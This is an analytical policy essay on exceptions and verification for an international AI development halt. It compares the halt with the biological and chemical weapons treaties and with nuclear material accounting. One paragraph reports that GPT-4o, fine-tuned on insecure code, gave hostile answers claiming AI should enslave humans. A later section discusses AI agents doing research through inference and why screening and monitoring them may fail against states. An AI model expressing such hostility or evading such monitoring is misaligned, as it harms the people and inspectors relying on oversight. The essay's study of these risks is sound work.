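Narrowness is harder to measure than compute. Scher suggests one test, meant to keep developers from building models that can do AI research. Computer code could make up no more than 5 percent of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

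A radar model would easily pass this test. A model that plans military campaigns might pass too, even though it would need broad knowledge of geography, politics and human behavior. A model that finds flaws in software would fail because it has to learn from code. The test therefore catches one dangerous ability but misses others, since a model trained on biology papers and no code could help someone design a weapon.

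Low scores are also weak evidence, because better prompting or a little more training may later raise them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors proved a model scored below the limit on a particular test, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the real danger.

How the developer built the model matters more. If a ministry trains a model from scratch on radar images alone, the model cannot hold a conversation or write a program, however it is prompted. But developers increasingly make specialized systems by adapting general ones. In 2023, Google built the robot controller RT-2 by further training models already trained on images and text. A system built this way may keep many of the original model's general abilities.

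Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were then harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans, although the researchers had not trained it to give such answers.

A treaty could reserve the easier rules for models trained from scratch on a single kind of data. Anything built on a general model would count as post-training, as it already does in the MIRI draft if the general model predates the agreement. The ministry would breach the rules if it declared a run as radar training but included large quantities of ordinary text or code. Inspectors would have to examine at least a sample of the data to detect this, so exempting military data from foreign inspection would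 greatly weaken this arrangement.

### Finding software flaws

Defensive research has the most persuasive purpose of any permitted use, but it may be the riskiest. The biological and chemical weapons conventions also allow defensive work. In software, however, defenders and attackers both start by looking for a flaw.

Existing models can already do much of this. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a two-year competition for automated systems that find and fix software flaws. The teams built their systems with commercial language models and other tools, so none had to train a frontier model. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

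A halt could therefore allow defensive research with existing models without permitting any large training runs. It could also require armed forces to report each flaw to the software's maker within a fixed period. Google's security researchers generally give makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. The US government already has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for intelligence or military use, but under this rule it could no longer keep any. A sign of a breach would be a program that ran thousands of chips to search for flaws and produced hardly any fixes.

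Training a specialist model for defense would be more dangerous. The model would need to be trained on large amounts of code, and the skills it gained would also be useful for attacks and AI research. A rule allowing such training above the normal limits would give a government an easy excuse for building a much more capable model.

The need for that exception is not yet clear. Epoch AI detected no increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents, despite the release of Claude Fable 5. But a survey of the public is weak evidence about attacks on military networks, and three months is a short time.

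### How the MIRI draft would grant exceptions

Under the draft, the technical body may make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The body's director-general may add other activities that he or she considers safe. An exception either permits supervised runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or creates a presumption that the body will approve runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The United States and China can each veto either kind.

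Even with a presumption of approval, the developer would have to report its code, data and expected compute, and the American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse the run or demand changes. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

A Chinese inspector at the site would therefore have to agree before the US Army could train its radar model. China's armed forces would also need American approval. The safest feature of this arrangement is that the limits stay in place whenever the two countries disagree. But either country could block harmless projects out of spite, or the two could trade approvals until both armies had exceptions that neither should have. Other countries would have no veto. India, for instance, would need consent from both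 the US and China to train a medium-sized model for its own defense.

Negotiators could make the exceptions less arbitrary by agreeing in advance on a short list of permitted military uses, each with a compute limit and an expiry date. Inspectors would then check whether a project matched the list, with less room for personal judgment. Every member could also see how much compute the exceptions allowed in total.

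### When inference is the danger

The main objection to this design is that running an existing model may be enough to do what the halt was meant to prevent. Barnett would permit inference only because he judges that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help develop a model that could. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference.

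That judgment looks less secure now. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed and trained a small language model. It predicted text better than a model made with a published human recipe and took half the compute to train, about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in roughly two hours. Claude replaced the recipe's training technique with another known one, so this shows skilled engineering more than original discovery. Success with a small model also may not carry over to a frontier one.

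Small experiments can still advance AI. Scher cites earlier work by Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. An army could have its AI agents search for better methods while staying within the halt's limit on training compute.

The ministry could also run many agents using only inference. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to generate one token. Even at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for each chip, the ministry's 20,000 H100-equivalents could produce ten million tokens per second, enough to run 100,000 agents at once if each generated 100 tokens per second.

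Outsiders would have trouble seeing what the agents were doing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides an AI company's computing into serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. These uses become hard to tell apart once AI does the research, because an agent inventing a training method uses the chips in much the same way as an agent answering a customer. If the agents found a better method, the ministry could train a far better model within the limits. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains as high as 60-fold. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year from now would match a run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today.

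Scher replies that inspectors could require software that screens what models read and write for signs of forbidden research. They could also restrict chips to a list of approved models that are poor at such research, and review the code for large training runs and reject any new methods. This last check may be the most useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need to test its discoveries on a big cluster, which inspectors would be monitoring.

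The first two measures are much weaker against a government. AI companies already screen their own models for misuse, but a state would have to prove to its rivals that it screened everything. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. They also wouldn't cover a hidden cluster of 16 chips, which could run a leading open model without anyone's approval. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, since a project with capable AI may no longer need human experts, only computing power.

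The objection applies equally to an all-inclusive halt that restricts only training, because that design permits the same inference. A commercial-only halt would also permit it, and would let armies train frontier models too. Banning all inference would avoid the problem in principle, but governments could not enforce the ban on models that people had already downloaded.

A workable version would have to regulate models according to what they can do. Armed forces could use older and weaker models freely, but could run the strongest only in declared data centers, with screening for AI research and a limit on how many chips worked together. If tests later showed that a freely used model could do dangerous work, the technical body could move it to the stricter group. Armed forces would have to let outsiders check how they used their best models, an intrusion that many of them would have hoped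 this compromise would avoid.

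## How the biological and chemical weapons treaties permit defensive work

Governments have tried two ways of banning a weapon while letting armed forces prepare to defend against it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, and there are no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also uses a purpose test, but for the most dangerous chemicals it limits quantities and equipment too, and international inspectors check those limits. A halt that permitted some state uses of AI could copy either approach.

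### The purpose test for biology

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work includes making vaccines, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but may not grow the same bacteria to fill a bomb. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no explicit exception for protective work.

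The convention sets no numerical limits. Any figure would have been hard to choose because microbes multiply, so a laboratory with one legal vial could soon grow much more. The convention also has no formal way to verify compliance, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, so in practice each government judges its own defensive work. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

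The Soviet Union took advantage of this almost immediately. It was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain, but it secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also did genuine civilian research on drugs and vaccines. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people.

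In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for more than a decade outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed. The treaty had done little to expose the violation.

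### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The Soviet program was a plain breach, but the purpose test also leaves room for honest disagreement. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that the government considered defensive. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, identified the agency behind each project, and Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, described the work:

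- **Bacchus.** The Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts. It wanted to know how easily others could do the same and what signs would give such a plant away. The factory made only harmless substitutes for real agents.
- **Clear Vision.** The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb that it feared was for sale. The model had no fuse.
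- **Jefferson.** The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax, reportedly developed in Russia, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. It had not yet made any.

At a briefing that day, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the convention allowed "purely defensive" work with small quantities of an agent. When a reporter asked how much anthrax that meant, Clarke had no figure, though she had asked the same question before the briefing. She told reporters that lawyers had reviewed the work and officials had briefed Congress, but both checks were internal to the U.S. government.

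Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Clear Vision was the hardest project to defend, because the ban on delivery equipment has no exception for protective work. The CIA could argue that a model built for testing was not "designed" for hostile purposes.

All three projects had plausible defensive aims, and there is no evidence that the United States meant to use the results as weapons. But a foreign government relying on press reports could not have distinguished them from weapons work. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to object if another country had done the same work, and that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own projects as biodefense.

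James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, was less worried. He thought arguable violations rarely became big issues unless some state took them up for unrelated reasons. That may be tolerable when each violation is small, but under an AI halt, a single training run that arguably violated it could produce the kind of model the halt was meant to prevent.

### The failure to add inspections

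Six weeks before these disclosures, the United States had rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which states had been negotiating since 1995. The 218-page final draft of the plan combined declarations, regular visits and investigations of suspected breaches. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states at the talks supported the draft as the basis for an agreement.

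In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the rejection by comparing biology with chemistry. He argued that the chemicals used to make chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognizable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Negotiators could require states to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

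Mahley also objected that inspections would expose secrets about American defenses. He argued that requiring states to declare all their defensive work would put those secrets at too much risk, while exempting some of it would let a cheat hide a weapons program in the gaps. When reporters asked whether the three secret projects had influenced the decision, Clarke answered "absolutely not". When a reporter then pointed out that the plan would have opened the projects to inspection on demand, she complained that it would make biodefense very hard. The defensive exception had given a government a reason to oppose inspections that could have shown whether it was using the exception honestly.

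The talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. They might have failed anyway, because some other states demanded an end to export controls that the United States wanted to keep.

That leaves the annual reports that states agreed in 1986 to exchange, which since 1991 have also covered national biodefense programs. The United States had left the three projects out of its reports. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* explains that the reports are not legally binding, that fewer than half of the members filed one in any year before 2021, and that the convention assigns nobody to analyze them. Participation has since improved, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 113 reports in 2024, from about 60 percent of members. It also notes broad agreement that the reports contain too little detail to judge compliance.

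BWC members are still discussing verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they finished a negotiating session in August 2026 with only five working days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 conference.

### The numerical limits for chemicals

The chemical convention begins with a similar purpose test. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. These purposes include industry, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

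The convention adds stricter rules for chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have few or no peaceful uses. The rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allow a state to hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may never have more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

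The rules also limit where a state can make them:

| Place of production | Purposes allowed | Production limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Within the state's total of one tonne | Yes |
| One further facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 grams and up to 10 kilograms a year at each | Yes |
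| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 grams a year at each | No |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters. Vessels larger than 5 liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total, and the state may not set up its production lines to run continuously.

These equipment limits slow down anyone who tries to cheat. A liter of nerve agent weighs roughly a kilogram. Even if the larger vessels could be filled with pure product, one batch would yield about 500 kilograms, so a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes would take at least 2,000 batches. Real yields would be lower because the vessels also have to hold solvents and other ingredients. A state could exceed one tonne fairly quickly, but inspectors would have many chances to notice before it built an arsenal on the old scale.

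These rules restrict military work more than civilian work. A university may make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research without declaring it, but an army may not make any for protective purposes outside a declared facility. The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates civilian systems and exempts exclusively military ones.

A state must give the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, at least 180 days' notice before opening a declared facility. It must provide the exact location and a detailed technical description, which must include an equipment inventory and diagrams if the site is the single small-scale facility. Each year the state reports how much of each chemical it made, used and stored, and it declares its plans for the following year at least 90 days before that year begins. Before a state sends a Schedule 1 chemical to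 another member, both must normally give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on.

Inspectors then visit the sites and can install monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the state has declared its production correctly and has not exceeded one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that the quantities fit the stated need and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. Purpose still matters, but inspectors can ask a much narrower question than whether a whole program is defensive, such as whether a laboratory that tests gas masks needs eight kilograms of sarin.

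### What chemical inspectors found

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had verified by July 2023 that all of it was destroyed, according to OPCW (2025). The one-tonne allowance is about 0.0014% of that amount.

Few states use the allowance. At the end of 2024, 24 states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities between them, and inspectors visited 11 of them that year. The list of declarations for 2026 also contains 24 states (OPCW, 2026).

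The UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records that inspectors visited Britain's single small-scale facility, at the Porton Down defense laboratory, that year. Britain also sends the OPCW a yearly account of its chemical defense work, according to the government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A nuclear-armed state can evidently accept foreign inspectors at a military research site when the rules limit what they need to see.

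Syria's case is less encouraging. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program, but its government had to amend the declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production plant, four research sites and work on six chemical agents. By the end of 2024, OPCW inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's account and resolved only seven. Syrian forces also used chemical weapons repeatedly after the country joined.

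President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government opened more sites to inspectors. A Security Council briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) reported that at least two locations inspectors visited in 2025 might be sites that Syria should have declared. Inspection gave other states a written declaration to test and evidence that parts of it were false, although it did not stop Assad's government from lying. Nobody had such evidence about the Soviet biological program until Pasechnik defected.

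Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets. No state had requested one by the end of 2024. States may fear that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused country would retaliate by demanding one too.

### Police use and the Moscow theater siege

The one-tonne limit applies only to Schedule 1 chemicals. The convention's exception for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" sets no numerical limit, and its history resembles that of the biological treaty.

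In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system, and then stormed the building. LatestLY's *Nations Vote 85-10 for Ban on Developing Aerosol Nerve Agents* (2021) quotes the US State Department's figure of 129 dead hostages. Russia could argue that the exception for police work applied because it was enforcing the law against terrorists. But the same drugs and spraying equipment could incapacitate soldiers, and American officials suspected some countries of using the exception to hide weapons research.

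The convention's members responded 19 years later, in December 2021, when they voted 85 to 10 to treat any aerosol use of such drugs as inconsistent with law enforcement. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) cites scientific advice that the safety margin can be very low, because a spray spreads unevenly and people react differently to the same dose.

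Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, and told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that there were about 10,000 of them. Naming them would have been difficult, and chemists could have made new ones. The members instead based the decision on whether someone sprays the drug into the air, which outsiders can recognize. They no longer have to decide whether the police who sprayed it meant well. The decision does not cover tear gas or drugs delivered in other ways, so the State Department went too far in claiming that the vote effectively ended the exemption.

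Tear gas is an example of a permitted police tool that can reach a battlefield. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it for riot control but not as a method of warfare, and 137 states have declared that they possess riot control agents. In 2024 two independent laboratories working for the OPCW found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench on the front line in Ukraine. The samples came from the Ukrainian side, and the laboratories did not determine who had used the grenade.

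### The Novichok cases

A different weakness of numerical limits is that they apply only to things on a list. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

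Russia had never declared any Novichoks, and Schedule 1 did not list them. The attack was still illegal, because the convention's general definition covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. But without a listing, states had no specific duty to declare Novichok production or admit inspectors to check it. In 2019 members amended the schedules for the first time since the treaty took effect in 1997. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

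Even the longer list soon proved incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list. Forty-five states sent Russia formal questions in 2021, and according to the US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report*, Russia did not answer them in substance.

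The one-tonne ceiling was also irrelevant to these attacks, since an assassin needs far less than a gram. It protects against chemical warfare between armies, which requires tonnes. A halt's compute limit would have a similar gap if a small training run could produce something dangerous, or if developers found a method that the drafters had not anticipated. The chemical convention addresses this by combining a general ban with a list that members can update, but the first update took 22 years, which would be far too long for AI. The MIRI draft similarly combines a general ban on developing superintelligence with FLOP limits.

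### What an AI agreement could count

A numerical exception works only if inspectors have something to count, and for AI the obvious candidates are training compute and chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, because compliance with those rules looks relatively manageable to verify.

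Mahley's comparison of chemical plants and biological laboratories can be applied to AI hardware. A data center for frontier training resembles a chemical plant because few such sites exist and each needs unusual amounts of power, cooling and hardware. A cluster of 16 chips is more like a biological laboratory because thousands of organizations could own one and it would look much the same whatever its owner used it for.

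As training methods improve, AI becomes less like the chemical case and more like the biological one. One estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a little over four years. The MIRI draft would not require approval for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to be enough to prevent misuse, because of algorithmic improvements, fine-tuning and open models.

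A halt could still borrow the idea of a single small-scale facility. For example, it could allow each state one declared center for defensive AI research, with no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier for each chip, the center could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 12 days, but 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than three years. As with the reaction vessels, the equipment limit would give inspectors time to discover a forbidden run, but it would not stop a state from using chips hidden elsewhere.

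### Judging whether a model is defensive

If a halt copied the biological convention, the imaginary ministry could describe its frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as research into protecting military networks. Its lawyers could approve the project, as American lawyers did with Jefferson, and foreign governments would have little evidence to contradict them. The description might be sincere, but a model that can repair a software flaw usually contains enough information to exploit it, and its parameters don't show which use its developers intended.

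Chemical inspectors arguably also judge purpose when they compare a quantity with a need, and the same comparison would work for some AI projects. If a ministry asked for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that only reads radar images, inspectors could point to similar models that needed a thousandth as much.

It is much harder to say how much compute a general defensive model needs. A laboratory that tests masks needs only enough nerve agent for its tests, and more would not make the masks better. But a more capable model would probably find more flaws in the ministry's software, so the ministry could always justify a larger run. Negotiators would have to choose a ceiling themselves and apply it even when a state had a good reason to exceed it.

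### Why a small allowance is different for AI

Defensive work with chemical agents can be limited to small quantities because the harm an agent can do depends partly on the amount. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a few liters of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, but it could not use the same sarin again. A laboratory can test a gas mask with a few grams of VX, which is too little to give its army a useful weapon.

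Defensive work on a frontier model can't be limited to a small sample, because the copy a ministry uses to test its defenses has the same abilities as one it could use in an attack. The ministry, or anyone who stole a copy, could run as many copies as their chips allowed. A ban like the chemical convention's on passing a Schedule 1 chemical to a third state would also be difficult to enforce for a file that fits on a portable drive.

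Germs are a closer comparison to AI models because they can multiply too, and a contagious one can spread on its own. But a stolen germ still needs someone skilled enough to keep it alive and grow it. Many agents also weaken in storage, while a copied model stays exactly as capable as the original.

The chemical treaty can allow each member one tonne of chemical agents. If all 193 members held their full allowance, the total would be 193 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the old stockpiles. But if an AI halt allowed each member one frontier model for defensive research, even the first could be one that nobody could control. The halt would have to limit defensive allowances to smaller training runs and permit no new frontier models, even for defensive research.

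## Counting AI chips whoever owns them

Other states have to know how many AI chips a government has before they can cap its computing for any purpose, including defensive research. Owner-neutral chip accounting tracks every AI chip from the factory to its destruction, whether a company, a ministry or an army holds it. Inspectors start at the few factories that make AI chips, so they do not need a list of secret military programs.

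### From the factory to the scrapyard

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has detailed rules for monitoring each step of AI chip production. The rules cover the making of processors and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to them, and then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

The industry is concentrated enough to make this realistic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty. But Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

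Suppose the imaginary ministry orders 2,000 chips for its closed base. Its government would have to notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days before delivery. The transfer would need the body's approval, and inspectors could watch it. The body would normally approve sales between members and reject sales to outsiders.

The ministry would then enter the chips in a register. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The ministry could not avoid registration by dividing its 20,000 H100-equivalents into 1,250 groups of 16, because chips in the same place count as one cluster. It also could not escape monitoring by rotating small groups among different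 sites.

The draft counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Without that rule, the ministry could report 2,000 working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. The draft also forbids salvaging or reselling parts without permission.

Finally, inspectors compare the records with the chips they can find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Checking what the chips are doing requires other methods.

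### Why the count reaches state programs

Governments get their AI chips from the same factories as companies. If factory records show that a distributor received 1,000 chips but the registers list only 900, inspectors can ask the government of the country where the missing 100 were last recorded to produce them. Inspectors can do this without guessing whether a startup or an intelligence agency has the chips. That government could show them the chips without explaining what they are for.

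Exempting state programs from the count would also make it harder to check companies. If governments held two million H100-equivalents that they did not have to register, the registered total would always fall two million short of the world total, and a company could hide 50,000 chips in that gap. A commercial-only halt would therefore need a figure for state-owned chips even if it did not limit their use.

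Governments would have to reveal where they keep their military computers, but they have shared comparable secrets before. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons, and only the other party needed to see each list.

### The balance

The comparison comes down to one equation:

chips produced − chips registered − chips certified destroyed = chips unaccounted for

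Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Suppose that all members' registers together contain 18.7 million and that inspectors have certified the destruction of 0.3 million. Treating sales as production, the balance is:

20.0 million − 18.7 million − 0.3 million = 1.0 million

This result depends heavily on the production estimate. If that estimate could be wrong by 5 percent either way, it could be off by as much as one million H100-equivalents, and the true gap could be anywhere from zero to two million. One million would fill ten data centers that hold 100,000 each, or a hundred that hold 10,000 each. Inspectors could not tell from this calculation whether everyone was honest or several governments were cheating.

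Errors of this size happen. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data on chip ownership, which had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent. It had failed to subtract some of the software company Oracle's chips from a category for other owners.

The ordinary uncertainty in chip counts is larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its figures on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. Some of these errors probably cancel out in the total, but it is still unlikely to be accurate to within 5 percent. The database also omits smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips.

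As the stock of chips grows, the same percentage error also represents more chips each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grew that fast during 2026, it would reach 52 million H100-equivalents by year's end, and a 5 percent error would be 2.6 million of them.

Part of the gap would have innocent causes. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because it assumes new chips take about three months to install. A register that omitted chips in warehouses would therefore miss about four million. If 2 percent of the stock were in groups too small to require registration, another 400,000 H100-equivalents would be legally missing from the register.

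Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100, but they expect few such chips to remain outside the registers even without this rule. The stricter rule looks worthwhile if states are the main concern, because without it a ministry could claim that its missing chips had gone to thousands of small buyers.

Inspectors would also have to agree on units. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while MIRI's draft treaty uses 16-bit numbers. The two methods usually give similar results, but not for Google's TPU v4. The H100 is faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers and the TPU v4 is not, so the TPU v4 counts for about half as much in Epoch AI's figures as it would under the draft treaty. Inspectors could avoid this problem by counting individual chips first and converting them afterward.

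### What serial numbers change

With factory records, inspectors could count the chips produced instead of estimating the number. If each chip also had a serial number, they could identify missing chips and trace each one to its last recorded owner.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips equals about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The reports do not prove that the chips went to China, and there may be an innocent explanation. But the import records and site count let investigators identify a specific company to question, which they could not have done from a world total.

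Someone could still falsify the records inside a factory. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one silicon wafer, and some of them are defective. If a plant processed 100,000 wafers a year and reported that 70 percent of the chips worked when 71 percent did, it would have 60,000 good chips that appeared in no record. Inspectors would have to watch the plant test its chips and destroy the rejects.

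Memory provides a second check. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 60,000 extra chips would need 300,000 extra stacks, usually made by a different company. The plant would have to falsify the memory supplier's records as well as its own to hide the chips.

A chipmaker may also count its chips correctly without knowing who is buying them. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American export controls. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company. Tracking chips to the building where they are installed is therefore more reliable than trusting the name on the order.

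Future chips might confirm their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response time would show roughly how far away the chips were. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A military computer disconnected from outside networks could not respond, so inspectors would still have to visit it.

### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

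The IAEA uses a similar balance for uranium and plutonium. For each plant, it takes the material recorded at the last inventory, adds what has arrived or been produced, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is there now. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for."

Inspectors compare the difference with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

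At large plants, ordinary measurement errors can exceed this amount. A plant might extract 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent at such plants, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant, a discrepancy accumulated over 25 years. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms.

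Military accounts can be even less exact. In 1996 the US Energy Department published a history of American plutonium since 1944. The country had produced or acquired about 111 tonnes, and the department's records differed from its actual stock by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities. Officials attributed the gap mainly to measurement errors and poor early records. A government that honestly disclosed its military chip records might likewise be unable to match them to its stock.

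But chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to pipes or dissolve in waste. They are more like the fuel assemblies in an ordinary power reactor, which are solid and numbered. Inspectors count these assemblies individually and expect nothing to be missing, so any discrepancy means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something.

Negotiators would have to decide how many chips count as a significant quantity, which would depend on how quickly a hidden cluster could train a dangerous model. If they chose 1,000 H100-equivalents, the million missing in the example would be a thousand significant quantities. To notice one significant quantity missing from a stock of 20 million, inspectors would need records accurate to within 0.005 percent, which is realistic only if they count individual chips.

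Inspectors would not have to examine every chip on every visit. Suppose 1 percent of the ministry's registered chips were missing. A random sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip with a probability of:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent

If only 0.1 percent were missing, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, so inspectors would need larger samples or repeated visits. Between visits they could rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

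Checking declared stocks can still miss a secret program. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material while it worked on a bomb, partly at the site being inspected. In response, the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and wider access.

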